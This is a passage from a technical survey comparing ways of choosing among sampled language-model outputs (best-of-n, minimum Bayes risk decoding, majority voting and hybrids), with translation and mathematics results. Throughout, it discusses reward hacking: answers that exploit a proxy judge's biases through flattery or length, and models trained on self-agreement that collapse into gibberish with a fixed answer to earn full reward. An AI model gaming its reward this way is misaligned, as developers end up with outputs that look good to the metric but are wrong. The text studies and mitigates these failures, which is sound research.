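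Averaging a judge's grades can even help an exploit. Suppose a good answer deserves a 4 and an exploit deserves a 3, but the judge overrates the exploit by 1.5, and each grade also has random error with a standard deviation of 1. If we ignore rounding, the exploit wins 64% of the time when each answer is graded once and 97% of the time when 30 grades are averaged, because averaging reduces the random error but not the judge's bias.

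References could block some exploits by reducing *b*(*y*). For example, a judge might not penalize a flattering answer for missing advice unless it is also given an answer that contains the advice. The experiments do not test this, because best-of-n showed no sign of reward hacking that MBR could have prevented. With Llama 2 70B, the AlpacaEval win rates of both rules rose as the number of answers increased to about 20 and then levelled off, without the decline found in the experiments with small proxy reward models.

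The style of the selected answers also provides no evidence that best-of-n led to reward hacking that MBR avoided. With the Llama 3 models, 72% of the answers from Prometheus MBR contained a list, compared with 69% for best-of-n and 70% for greedy decoding. Vocabulary and readability barely differed.

### What the embedding results mean for MBR-BoN

The 1.4-point decline with SFR embeddings counts against MBR-BoN, which uses embeddings to measure similarity. It suggests that, on everyday prompts, the answer nearest the centre of the pool is not reliably better than the model's default answer.

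Length may be part of the reason. MBR with SFR embeddings returned much longer answers than Prometheus MBR, whose answers were longer than those from greedy decoding or best-of-n. This supports the suspicion that the similarity term in MBR-BoN works partly by favouring length. A preference for longer answers could also help explain why MBR decoding did better than random sampling in Ichihara and colleagues' experiments, because their gold rewards were not adjusted for length. The advantage disappeared on AlpacaEval 2.0, which does adjust for length.

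The result depends on the embedding model. On the smallest and largest Llama 2 models, the average change from greedy decoding was −1.45 points with SFR, −0.5 with NVEmbed and +1.6 with Nomic. All three rank highly on general embedding benchmarks, so a high rank there does not guarantee a good utility function. Anyone using MBR-BoN should probably try several embedding models when tuning β.

These results do not rule out MBR-BoN, because its similarity term only has to lower the scores of outliers, not pick the best answer. Wu and colleagues suspect that embeddings miss fine differences between answers with similar meanings, but an embedding-based measure could still give a low score to an answer unrelated to the question.

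A judge's average grade could also replace the embedding, which would add information about quality to the second term. This would take far more computing time, and the judge would have its own biases.

### When the utility function is wrong

Translation offers the best evidence about such biases, because researchers there have many automatic metrics and a detailed method for human evaluation. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* found in 2021 that MBR decoding still favoured short translations and common words, and traced this to the metrics used as utility functions. But MBR decoding did make translation more robust when the training data contained untranslated copies of source sentences. Such a copy resembles few of the other samples, so MBR decoding should reject it as an outlier.

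A year later, *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* reported that MBR decoding with BLEURT produced significantly better translations according to human raters. Kovacs and colleagues (2024) found no such improvement when they tested newer metrics on translations by Google's Gemini. They selected from 128 samples per passage, and their raters marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs. Each translation received an error score from 0 (best) to 25.

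The table gives the average error scores. MetricX compares a translation with a reference, so it can serve as the utility function in minimum Bayes risk decoding. MetricX-QE uses only the source text and the translation, so picking the translation with the best MetricX-QE score is a form of best-of-n.

| | All errors | Accuracy | Fluency | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
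| Existing human translation | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Best-of-n with MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Best 32 by MetricX-QE, then MBR with MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Best 32 by several metrics, then MBR with several metrics | 1.27 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Average rank under several metrics | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

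Best-of-n with MetricX-QE was significantly worse than greedy decoding. MBR with MetricX was not significantly different from greedy decoding overall, but it was significantly worse for Chinese to English, where the error score rose from 2.56 to 3.15. Both methods reduced style and terminology errors but made the translations less accurate.

Several other automatic metrics, including XCOMET and CometKiwi, scored the MetricX-QE selections above the greedy translations that human raters preferred. The usual precaution of evaluating with a different metric from the one used for selection therefore did not reveal the problem. A gold reward model has the same weakness when it shares errors with the proxy.

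In one example, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the Chinese text says, "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." MBR decoding with MetricX and with XCOMET chose the same fluent translation, in which the seller does not have the item in stock. A rater marked this as a serious accuracy error, but both metrics scored the translation highly. Kovacs and colleagues point out that reference-based metrics such as MetricX do not use the source text, so MBR decoding can favour fluent but invented content that appears in many of the samples.

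COMET22 and CometKiwi gave this translation lower scores, and the methods that used several metrics avoided it. Across all six language pairs, those methods reduced the error score from 1.52 to 1.27, a highly significant improvement. If the metrics have different biases, averaging over them reduces *b*(*y*), which averaging over references does not change. Biases that all the metrics share would remain.

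The fifth and sixth rows of the table are especially relevant to MBR-BoN, because both combine a reference-free score with MBR decoding. The combination did no better than greedy decoding when it used two metrics from the MetricX family, but clearly did better with a wider range of metrics. The choice of metrics mattered more than combining the two kinds of score.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the earlier gains from a single metric came mainly from better fluency and style. Modern language models already write fluently, and raters found fewer errors in the greedy translations than in the existing human ones. Selection then has less to improve, and the metric's bias does proportionally more harm. The same could happen with chatbots. Wu and colleagues likewise expect small judges to stop being useful for very strong models on complex tasks.

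### Utilities designed for the task

Two papers from 2026 compare answers by features that matter for a particular task. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* converts each answer into a simple structure, such as a list of the items it names. It then returns the items that appear in at least half of the samples.

This would remove some exploits. A program that reduces the answer to a list strips out flattery, padding and formatting, and the method drops an invented item that appears in only one of 20 samples. It still keeps errors that most samples share, and it drops correct items that fewer than half of them mention. If a model were asked which oceans border the United States and its three samples answered "Pacific", "Atlantic" and "Indian", the method would return an empty list.

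The improvement was largest where the samples disagreed, but its size also depended on the measure. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the average number of wrong or missing items fell from 0.84 for the most typical sample to 0.73 for the rebuilt list. The F1 score, which also combines correctness and completeness, rose only from 0.570 to 0.576. The method was designed to reduce the number of wrong or missing items, so the smaller change in F1 is a reason for caution. The paper did not test the method against exploits, and an ordinary chat answer has no obvious structure to rebuild.

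Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, do not compare the answers with each other at all. They had language models write reviews of research papers and replies to students. For a review, a judge grades how good each candidate would be if the paper deserved a certain score, and the rule averages over the possible scores according to their estimated probabilities:

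$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{\omega} p(\omega \mid x)\, U(y, \omega).$$

Here ω is a possible review score or, for tutoring, a possible teaching strategy. The number of grades grows only linearly with *n*, and an answer gets no credit for resembling the rest of the pool, so a bad answer gains no advantage from appearing many times.

Separate reward models preferred the selected answers to random samples. When Mistral Small 3.2 reviewed papers submitted to a machine learning conference, the method raised the reviews' score for actionable advice from 1.92 to 2.26 on a scale from 1 to 4, and their scores on the other three criteria by 0.09 to 0.16. Daheim and Gurevych suspect that actionability improved most because their grading prompt mentioned it first. If so, the order of the criteria in the utility function's prompt affected which reviews the method selected. The study used no human raters,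 so errors that the judge and the reward models share could have gone undetected.

They also tried a more cautious rule that maximizes the grade under the worst plausible ω. For tutoring, its replies won only 39.3% of comparisons with random samples, against 54.3% for the averaging rule. The plausible strategies often included giving a generic reply or telling the student the solution. Because these strategies earned the lowest grades, the cautious rule selected the replies that suited them best. In a test on reviews with pools of 16 to 192 candidates, the averaging rule improved as the pool grew, but the cautious rule got worse.

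## Tests on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics problems test agreement more cleanly than open-ended prompts. A program can extract the final answer from each solution, count how many solutions reach it, and compare it with the known result, so the experimenter needs neither a gold reward model nor human raters. In these tests, rules that combine agreement with reward usually beat best-of-n, often by several percentage points, but their lead over voting alone can be small.

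### Majority voting as MBR decoding

Majority voting, which many papers call self-consistency, returns the most common final answer in the pool. It is the special case of MBR decoding mentioned earlier, with the utility function

$$U(y, y') = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a(y) = a(y') \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *a*(*y*) is the final answer that solution *y* reaches. The MBR score of a solution is then the share of the pool with the same final answer. If 40 of 100 solutions arrive at 12, each of those 40 has an MBR score of 0.4.

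This utility function avoids two problems of text similarity. It ignores the reasoning, so a long solution has no advantage over a short one. It also gives no credit for near matches, so an answer that falls between two popular answers gets no votes from the samples that gave either one.

The derivation also helps explain an earlier finding that voting works better with random samples than with the results of a search for probable texts. Bertsch and colleagues point out that random samples give the unbiased estimate that MBR decoding relies on.

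With this utility function, MBR-BoN would add β times an answer's vote share to its reward. Most of the rules below combine vote share and reward in other ways.

### Voting among the highest-scoring solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) was one of the first papers to report that best-of-n got worse in large pools. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues introduced the GSM8K problems and a reward model they called a verifier. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right, and trained the verifier to predict those labels.

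With a 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy on new problems rose until the pool contained about 400 solutions and then fell. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the decline to "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Inconsistent human preferences cannot explain the decline, because the labels came from known answers. The labels were still flawed, because a solution could reach the right number through bad reasoning and be labelled correct.

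Cobbe and colleagues then took a majority vote on the final answer among the highest-scoring solutions. This worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 samples, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. With 30 votes, a single overrated solution has only one, so an exploit's answer can be selected only if several high-scoring solutions share it. Drawing one of the top 30 solutions at random, as Sriraman and Block propose, would still return the exploit one time in 30.

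### Discarding rare answers

Di, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-Majority*, use agreement as an entry requirement. Their rule has three steps:

1. Sample *n* solutions and group them by final answer.
2. Discard every answer whose share of the pool is below a threshold α.
3. Return the remaining answer with the highest reward, or the *k* highest if the task allows *k* attempts.

Despite the method's name, an answer only has to reach the frequency threshold α, not win a majority. With 500 solutions and α = 0.015, it must appear at least eight times. An answer below the threshold is rejected whatever its reward, whereas under MBR-BoN a large enough reward can outweigh any similarity penalty. Among answers that reach the threshold, the method chooses by reward alone.

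Di and colleagues prove bounds for this rule under two assumptions. Let *R* be the proxy reward and *R*\* the true reward, both between 0 and 1. The first assumption, which Huang and colleagues also make, is that the proxy's root-mean-square error on the reference model's answers is at most ε. The second is that exactly one answer *y*\* is best, with a true reward of 1. The proxy's error on that answer is ε_opt. The coverage coefficient is

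$$C^* = \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^*)},$$

which is roughly how many samples it takes to see the right answer once. If the model reaches it 2% of the time, *C*\* is 50. The bounds concern the shortfall, meaning how far the best of the *k* submitted answers falls below a true reward of 1 on average. The table gives them up to constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Shortfall |
|---|---|
| Majority voting | At least a constant in the worst case, however large the pool |
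| Best-of-n, for *n* above *C*\* | At least min(1, ε√(*n*/*k*)) in the worst case |
| Best-of-Majority, in a large enough pool | At most ε_opt + ε√(*C*\*/*k*) |
| Any rule | At least ε_opt + ε√(*C*\*/*k*) in the worst case |

Voting fails whenever a wrong answer is more common than the right one, and more samples make that failure more certain. Di and colleagues show that weighting the votes by reward does not always help, even if the rewards are perfectly accurate. In their counterexample, answers that deserve half credit are common enough to outvote the best one. When answers can only be right or wrong, a perfect reward model could prevent this failure by giving wrong answers no weight.

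The bound for best-of-n grows with √*n*, like the one that Huang and colleagues proved for a single submitted answer. If *n* is below *C*\*, the pool may well not contain the right answer. When *n* is tuned to be close to *C*\*, best-of-n has a worst-case bound of the same form as Best-of-Majority's. The advantage of Best-of-Majority is therefore that it stays safe in larger pools.

The rule still needs tuning, because the theorem sets the threshold α to 3/(4*C*\*), three quarters of the right answer's probability. That probability is unknown in advance and differs between problems. A threshold that is too low makes the rule behave more like best-of-n, while one that is too high can discard the right answer.

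### Why a frequent answer cannot be badly misjudged

An answer with probability *p* and reward error Δ contributes *p*Δ² to the average squared error. That contribution cannot exceed the total, so

$$p\,\Delta^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad |\Delta| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{p}}.$$

For ε = 0.05, this gives the following limits:

| Probability of the answer | 25% | 4% | 1% | 0.25% |
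|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible reward error | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be completely wrong about an answer that appears once in 400 samples, but not about one that appears once in four. The threshold removes rare answers that could be badly overrated, whether or not they are.

Suppose now that the right answer passes the threshold but the rule returns another answer *y*. The proxy must have scored *y* at least as highly, so *R*(*y*\*) − *R*(*y*) is at most zero. The true shortfall is

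$$R^*(y^*) - R^*(y) = \underbrace{[R^*(y^*) - R(y^*)]}_{\le\, \varepsilon_{\text{opt}}} + \underbrace{[R(y^*) - R(y)]}_{\le\, 0} + \underbrace{[R(y) - R^*(y)]}_{\le\, \varepsilon/\sqrt{p}}.$$

If the rule submits *k* answers, their errors share the same total, so at least one error must be smaller by a factor of √*k*. This is why the bound includes *k*.

The rest of the proof deals with chance, because the rule uses frequencies in a pool, not the true probabilities. In a large pool, very probably the right answer's frequency stays above three quarters of its expected value, and no answer less than a quarter as probable as the right one reaches that threshold. The second claim needs care because there may be millions of rare answers, and one could pass by luck. Di and colleagues therefore sort the rare answers into at most 4*C*\* groups, each with a small total probability. If a whole group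 stays below the threshold, so does every answer in it.

The constants in the proof make the guarantee weak for hard problems. With ε = 0.05 and a right answer that appears 25% of the time, the theorem requires about 470 samples and limits the shortfall to about 0.2 plus ε_opt. If the right answer appears only 2% of the time, the theorem requires about 7,900 samples and the 0.2 rises to 0.71. Real performance may be much better than these worst cases.

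### What the proof needs that free text lacks

The argument applies only when answers repeat. In a pool of 500 essays, each one is probably unique and so has a frequency of 0.2%, which means any frequency threshold discards all of them or none.

A similarity measure could group related essays, but the bound would then need another assumption. Suppose a group has a total probability of *P* and the reward errors of any two texts in it differ by at most δ. At least one text in the group has an error of at most ε/√*P*, so every text has an error of at most

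$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{P}} + \delta.$$

Flattery can make δ large, just as it can break the similar condition in the Wasserstein theorem. The bound is of little use when δ is large, so a high MBR score, unlike a high vote share, which limits the error on a final answer, does not limit how much the reward model overrates a text.

A similar difficulty exists in mathematics, because reward models score whole solutions, and two solutions with the same final answer can get very different scores. In their experiments, Di and colleagues therefore use the average reward of all solutions that reach an answer. The average error of a group cannot exceed its root-mean-square error, so the bound still holds for averages, but it would not hold for the highest reward in the group, which might belong to an exploit.

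Free text also rarely has a single best answer, and Di and colleagues leave the case of several equally good answers to future work. The theorem does not protect against a common exploit either, because a reward model that overrates the exploit has a large ε.

### How Best-of-Majority performed

Di and colleagues tested the rule with Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They sampled 500 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and in AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 2,000 to each problem in GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of problems for which at least one of the *k* submitted answers was right.

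| | MATH-500, *k* = 1 | MATH-500, *k* = 10 | AIME24, *k* = 1 | AIME24, *k* = 10 | GSM8K, *k* = 1 | GSM8K, *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 83.6 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 83.6 | 93.3 |
| α = 0.003 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 | 85.3 | 92.7 |
| α = 0.007 | 86.6 | 90.2 | 56.7 | 70.0 | 85.9 | 92.1 |
| α = 0.015 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 86.2 | 91.2 |
| Majority voting | 86.4 | 90.0 | 36.7 | 60.0 | 82.7 | 93.0 |

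On MATH-500, the best threshold beat best-of-n by 3.8 points with one submitted answer. A threshold of α = 0.003 gained 2.4 points, even though with 500 samples it only requires an answer to appear twice.

The lead over majority voting was one percentage point, or five problems out of 500, and it came from the best of several thresholds. A net gain of five could also be the result of larger changes in both directions. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends counting rescues, where a method replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, separately from regressions, where it does the opposite. Five rescues and no regressions would be much better evidence for a method than 25 rescues and 20 regressions.

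The pattern was reversed on AIME24, where best-of-n did far better than voting. The reward model evidently gave its highest scores to some right answers that were not the most common. The threshold added little, since 53.3% and 56.7% differ by a single problem.

High thresholds reduced accuracy when the rule could submit ten answers. The loss was tiny on MATH-500, but on AIME24 accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.0%. So for at least four of the 30 AIME24 problems, the right answer was among the ten with the highest rewards but made up less than 1.5% of the pool. This directly measures the loss of rare good answers that a preference for typical ones can cause.

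The best-of-n baseline also ranked answers by average reward, whereas ordinary best-of-n picks the single highest-scoring solution. Averaging evens out unusually high or low rewards for a common answer, but an answer that appears only once keeps the score of its one solution, even if that score is a fluke. Under ordinary best-of-n, a common answer has many chances at the top score. The baseline may therefore have been unusually prone to picking rare answers, which would exaggerate the benefit of removing them.

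Di and colleagues also varied the AIME24 pool from 100 to 2,000 solutions. Best-of-n tended to get worse as the pool grew, and voting did poorly at every size. With 200 or more solutions, Best-of-Majority outperformed both and did not decline significantly. This agrees with the theory, although small changes mean little on a test of 30 problems. A weaker, general-purpose reward model led to the same overall conclusions.

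### Voting over the winners of smaller pools

Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Majority of the Bests* that whether best-of-n finds the right answer depends partly on luck. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they estimated how often best-of-64 would find the right answer over repeated runs with new samples. The chance was between 10% and 90% for about 175 questions. When best-of-64 picks the right answer more often than any other, even if only 40% of the time, a vote over many runs would find it reliably.

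Repeating best-of-n with new samples would take a lot of compute, so the method reuses one pool. It draws thousands of random subsets of *m* solutions from the pool, allowing repeats, and picks the solution with the highest reward from each. It then returns the most common final answer among the picked solutions.

The subset size *m* determines how much the reward matters. With *m* = 1, every solution wins equally often and the rule is majority voting. With *m* = *n*, the highest-scoring solution appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins all of those, so the rule always agrees with best-of-n. Rakhsha and colleagues either set *m* to √*n* or search automatically for a size at which the distribution of winners is stable. Both choices came close to the best *m*.

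For *n* = 128 and *m* = 11, the highest-scoring solution wins about 8% of the subsets, and the top 11 together win about 63%. The method resembles the vote among top-ranked solutions that Cobbe and colleagues used, but a solution's weight falls gradually with its rank instead of dropping to zero at a cutoff. A lone exploit gets at most about 8% of the votes, however much the reward model overrates it.

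In the first section's example, half of the answers were right and 1% were badly overrated. With a large pool, the right answer wins most subsets if *m* is at most 68, even if all the overrated solutions share one wrong answer. With a pool of 1,000 and *m* = 31, the vote would almost always be right, while best-of-1,000 would almost always fail.

The experiments covered five sets of questions, three language models and two reward models, with 128 solutions per question. The method improved on best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 with the automatic choice of *m*. Weighted voting adds up the rewards of all solutions that reach the same answer.

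| Language model and reward model | Best-of-n | Majority voting | Weighted voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ArmoRM | 51.6 | 60.7 | 62.9 | 62.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ArmoRM | 52.2 | 52.9 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, ArmoRM | 60.6 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRM | 56.7 | 60.7 | 63.6 | 64.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 55.0 | 52.9 | 56.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GRM | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |

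The gains range from 2.5 to 11.4 points over best-of-n, but only from 0 to 2.5 points over weighted voting. Weighted voting was less dependable elsewhere, scoring 54.9% on a set of common-sense questions with Qwen and GRM, compared with 77.4% for Majority of the Bests and 77.7% for best-of-n.

Some of the improvement comes from the vote reducing the effect of bad luck, rather than from protection against exploits. This would help even if the reward errors were the same for right and wrong answers. However, best-of-*m* did worse than best-of-*n* when the language model rarely produced the right answer but the reward model was accurate, because a small subset often contained no right answer.

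Fernandez Astudillo, Sultan and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk*, combine votes and rewards in a way that also suits free text. When the language model that generates the answers also serves as the reference model, their rule is

$$\arg\max_{y \in Y} \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{R(x, y_j)/\beta}\, U(y, y_j).$$

Resembling a high-reward answer counts for more than resembling a low-reward one. With exact matching, a large β gives majority voting and a very small β gives best-of-n. Because the weights are exponential, β must be chosen carefully. At β = 0.2, an exploit whose reward is 0.8 higher than that of ordinary answers has as much weight as about 55 of them. Fernandez Astudillo and colleagues note that whether best-of-n or MBR decoding works better depends on how good the language model is relative to the reward model. The contrast between AIME24 and MATH-500 above fits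 this view.

### Agreement between different language models

Solutions from different language models may be less likely to share a mistake than solutions from a single model. Geuter and Kornhardt (2025), in *ROBON*, build a pool of solutions from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. At each step, their algorithm, RoBoN, uses agreement to choose among four candidates, one from each model, and adds the chosen one to the pool. The other three remain candidates for the next step. Once the pool is complete, ordinary best-of-n selects a solution from it.

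With the settings in the experiments, RoBoN admits the solution that gives the resulting pool the highest value of

$$0.4 \times \text{top reward} + 0.6 \times \text{share of the pool that agrees with the top-scoring solution}.$$

Rewards are percentiles from 0 to 1, so the reward term is at most 0.4. Suppose the pool has ten solutions, the best has a reward of 0.9, and six of the ten share its answer. Adding an exploit with a reward of 1 and a new answer would give 0.4 + 0.6/11 ≈ 0.45. Adding a solution that agrees with the current best would give 0.36 + 0.6 × 7/11 ≈ 0.74, so the exploit is not added. However, the first solution is added on reward alone because the pool is still empty. If it is an exploit, it will win the final best-of-n step unless a later solution scores higher.

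With 16 solutions per problem, RoBoN and best-of-n with a single model both averaged 54.8% across five sets of problems. With 256, RoBoN reached 58.1% and single-model best-of-n 56.3%. Taking an equal number of solutions from each model gave 56.0%, so mixing models did not by itself improve on using a single model.

The difference between RoBoN and single-model best-of-n was larger where best-of-n's accuracy declined. On MATH-500, best-of-n dropped from 83.5% with 16 solutions to 80.5% with 256, while RoBoN rose from 83.3% with 16 to 84.5% with 64, then fell to 83.8% with 256. Geuter and Kornhardt attribute the declines to reward hacking, which RoBoN reduced but did not eliminate. Changing the balance between reward and agreement had little effect, except that using the reward alone was clearly worse.

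Oddly, the four single models scored within about one point of each other on every problem set, although two specialize in programming and one in mathematics. Models this different would normally have different strengths, which is the reason for combining them.

Geuter and Kornhardt also tried admitting solutions by a weighted sum of each solution's own reward and agreement with the pool, but report that this did not work well. The sum has the same form as MBR-BoN with exact matching, but the result is only indirect evidence about MBR-BoN, which uses the sum to choose the final answer, not to build the pool. They suggest replacing exact matching with embedding similarity for open-ended tasks, but did not test this.

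### When most solutions are wrong

All of these rules depend to some extent on right answers being common. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes voting as amplifying the most common answer, right or wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, a vote over 100 samples is right about 29% of the time, and a vote over 1,000 about 4%.

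Such problems can be the norm when a test is too hard for the model. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two families of small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Voting hurt on 56.6% of the questions for the Qwen models and 65.7% for the Llama models, which performed close to chance. High agreement did not indicate that the answer was right. The multiple-choice format probably contributed, because wrong answers were spread over only a few options.

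### Training a model to agree with itself

Agreement becomes even less reliable when developers use it as a training reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the most common one and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to earn more reward, and the updated model generated the next set of solutions. The training never used the known answers.

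At first, accuracy rose on competition problems that were not in the training data, roughly doubling at its peak. With two of the three training sets, the peak was about as high as with training on known answers. With DAPO, the third and hardest set, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on known answers kept improving the model.

The agreement reward jumped when accuracy collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This earns full reward because identical answers always agree. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent the collapse.

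*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a stranger example in a smaller Qwen model. In both solutions the paper prints, the model worked out the right answer to a science question, such as 68.4 grams of sugar, and then gave 0 as its final answer. All its solutions agreed on 0, so it received full reward.

A model can also exploit a reward for agreement without giving every problem the same answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, under this kind of reward, the probability of the model's most likely answer to a given problem approaches 1, even if that answer is wrong. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), agreement on the AIME24 problems rose much faster when a model trained on its own votes than when it trained on known answers, but accuracy did not benefit.

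Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers. One percent of DAPO was enough.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training remained stable and reached a similar accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which they could identify by the original model's level of agreement.

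Later methods check whether right answers are disappearing from the vote, or require agreement across related questions as well. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that these safeguards still base the reward on the model's own answers.

This collapse becomes a risk if developers repeatedly train a model on answers with high MBR scores and then sample the next pools from the trained model. Selecting from a pool does not cause it alone, because selection does not change the reference model. If a model always wrote the same text, every answer would get the maximum MBR score of 1 under cosine similarity. The success of fixed majority answers suggests continuing to compare new answers with samples from the original model as a precaution.
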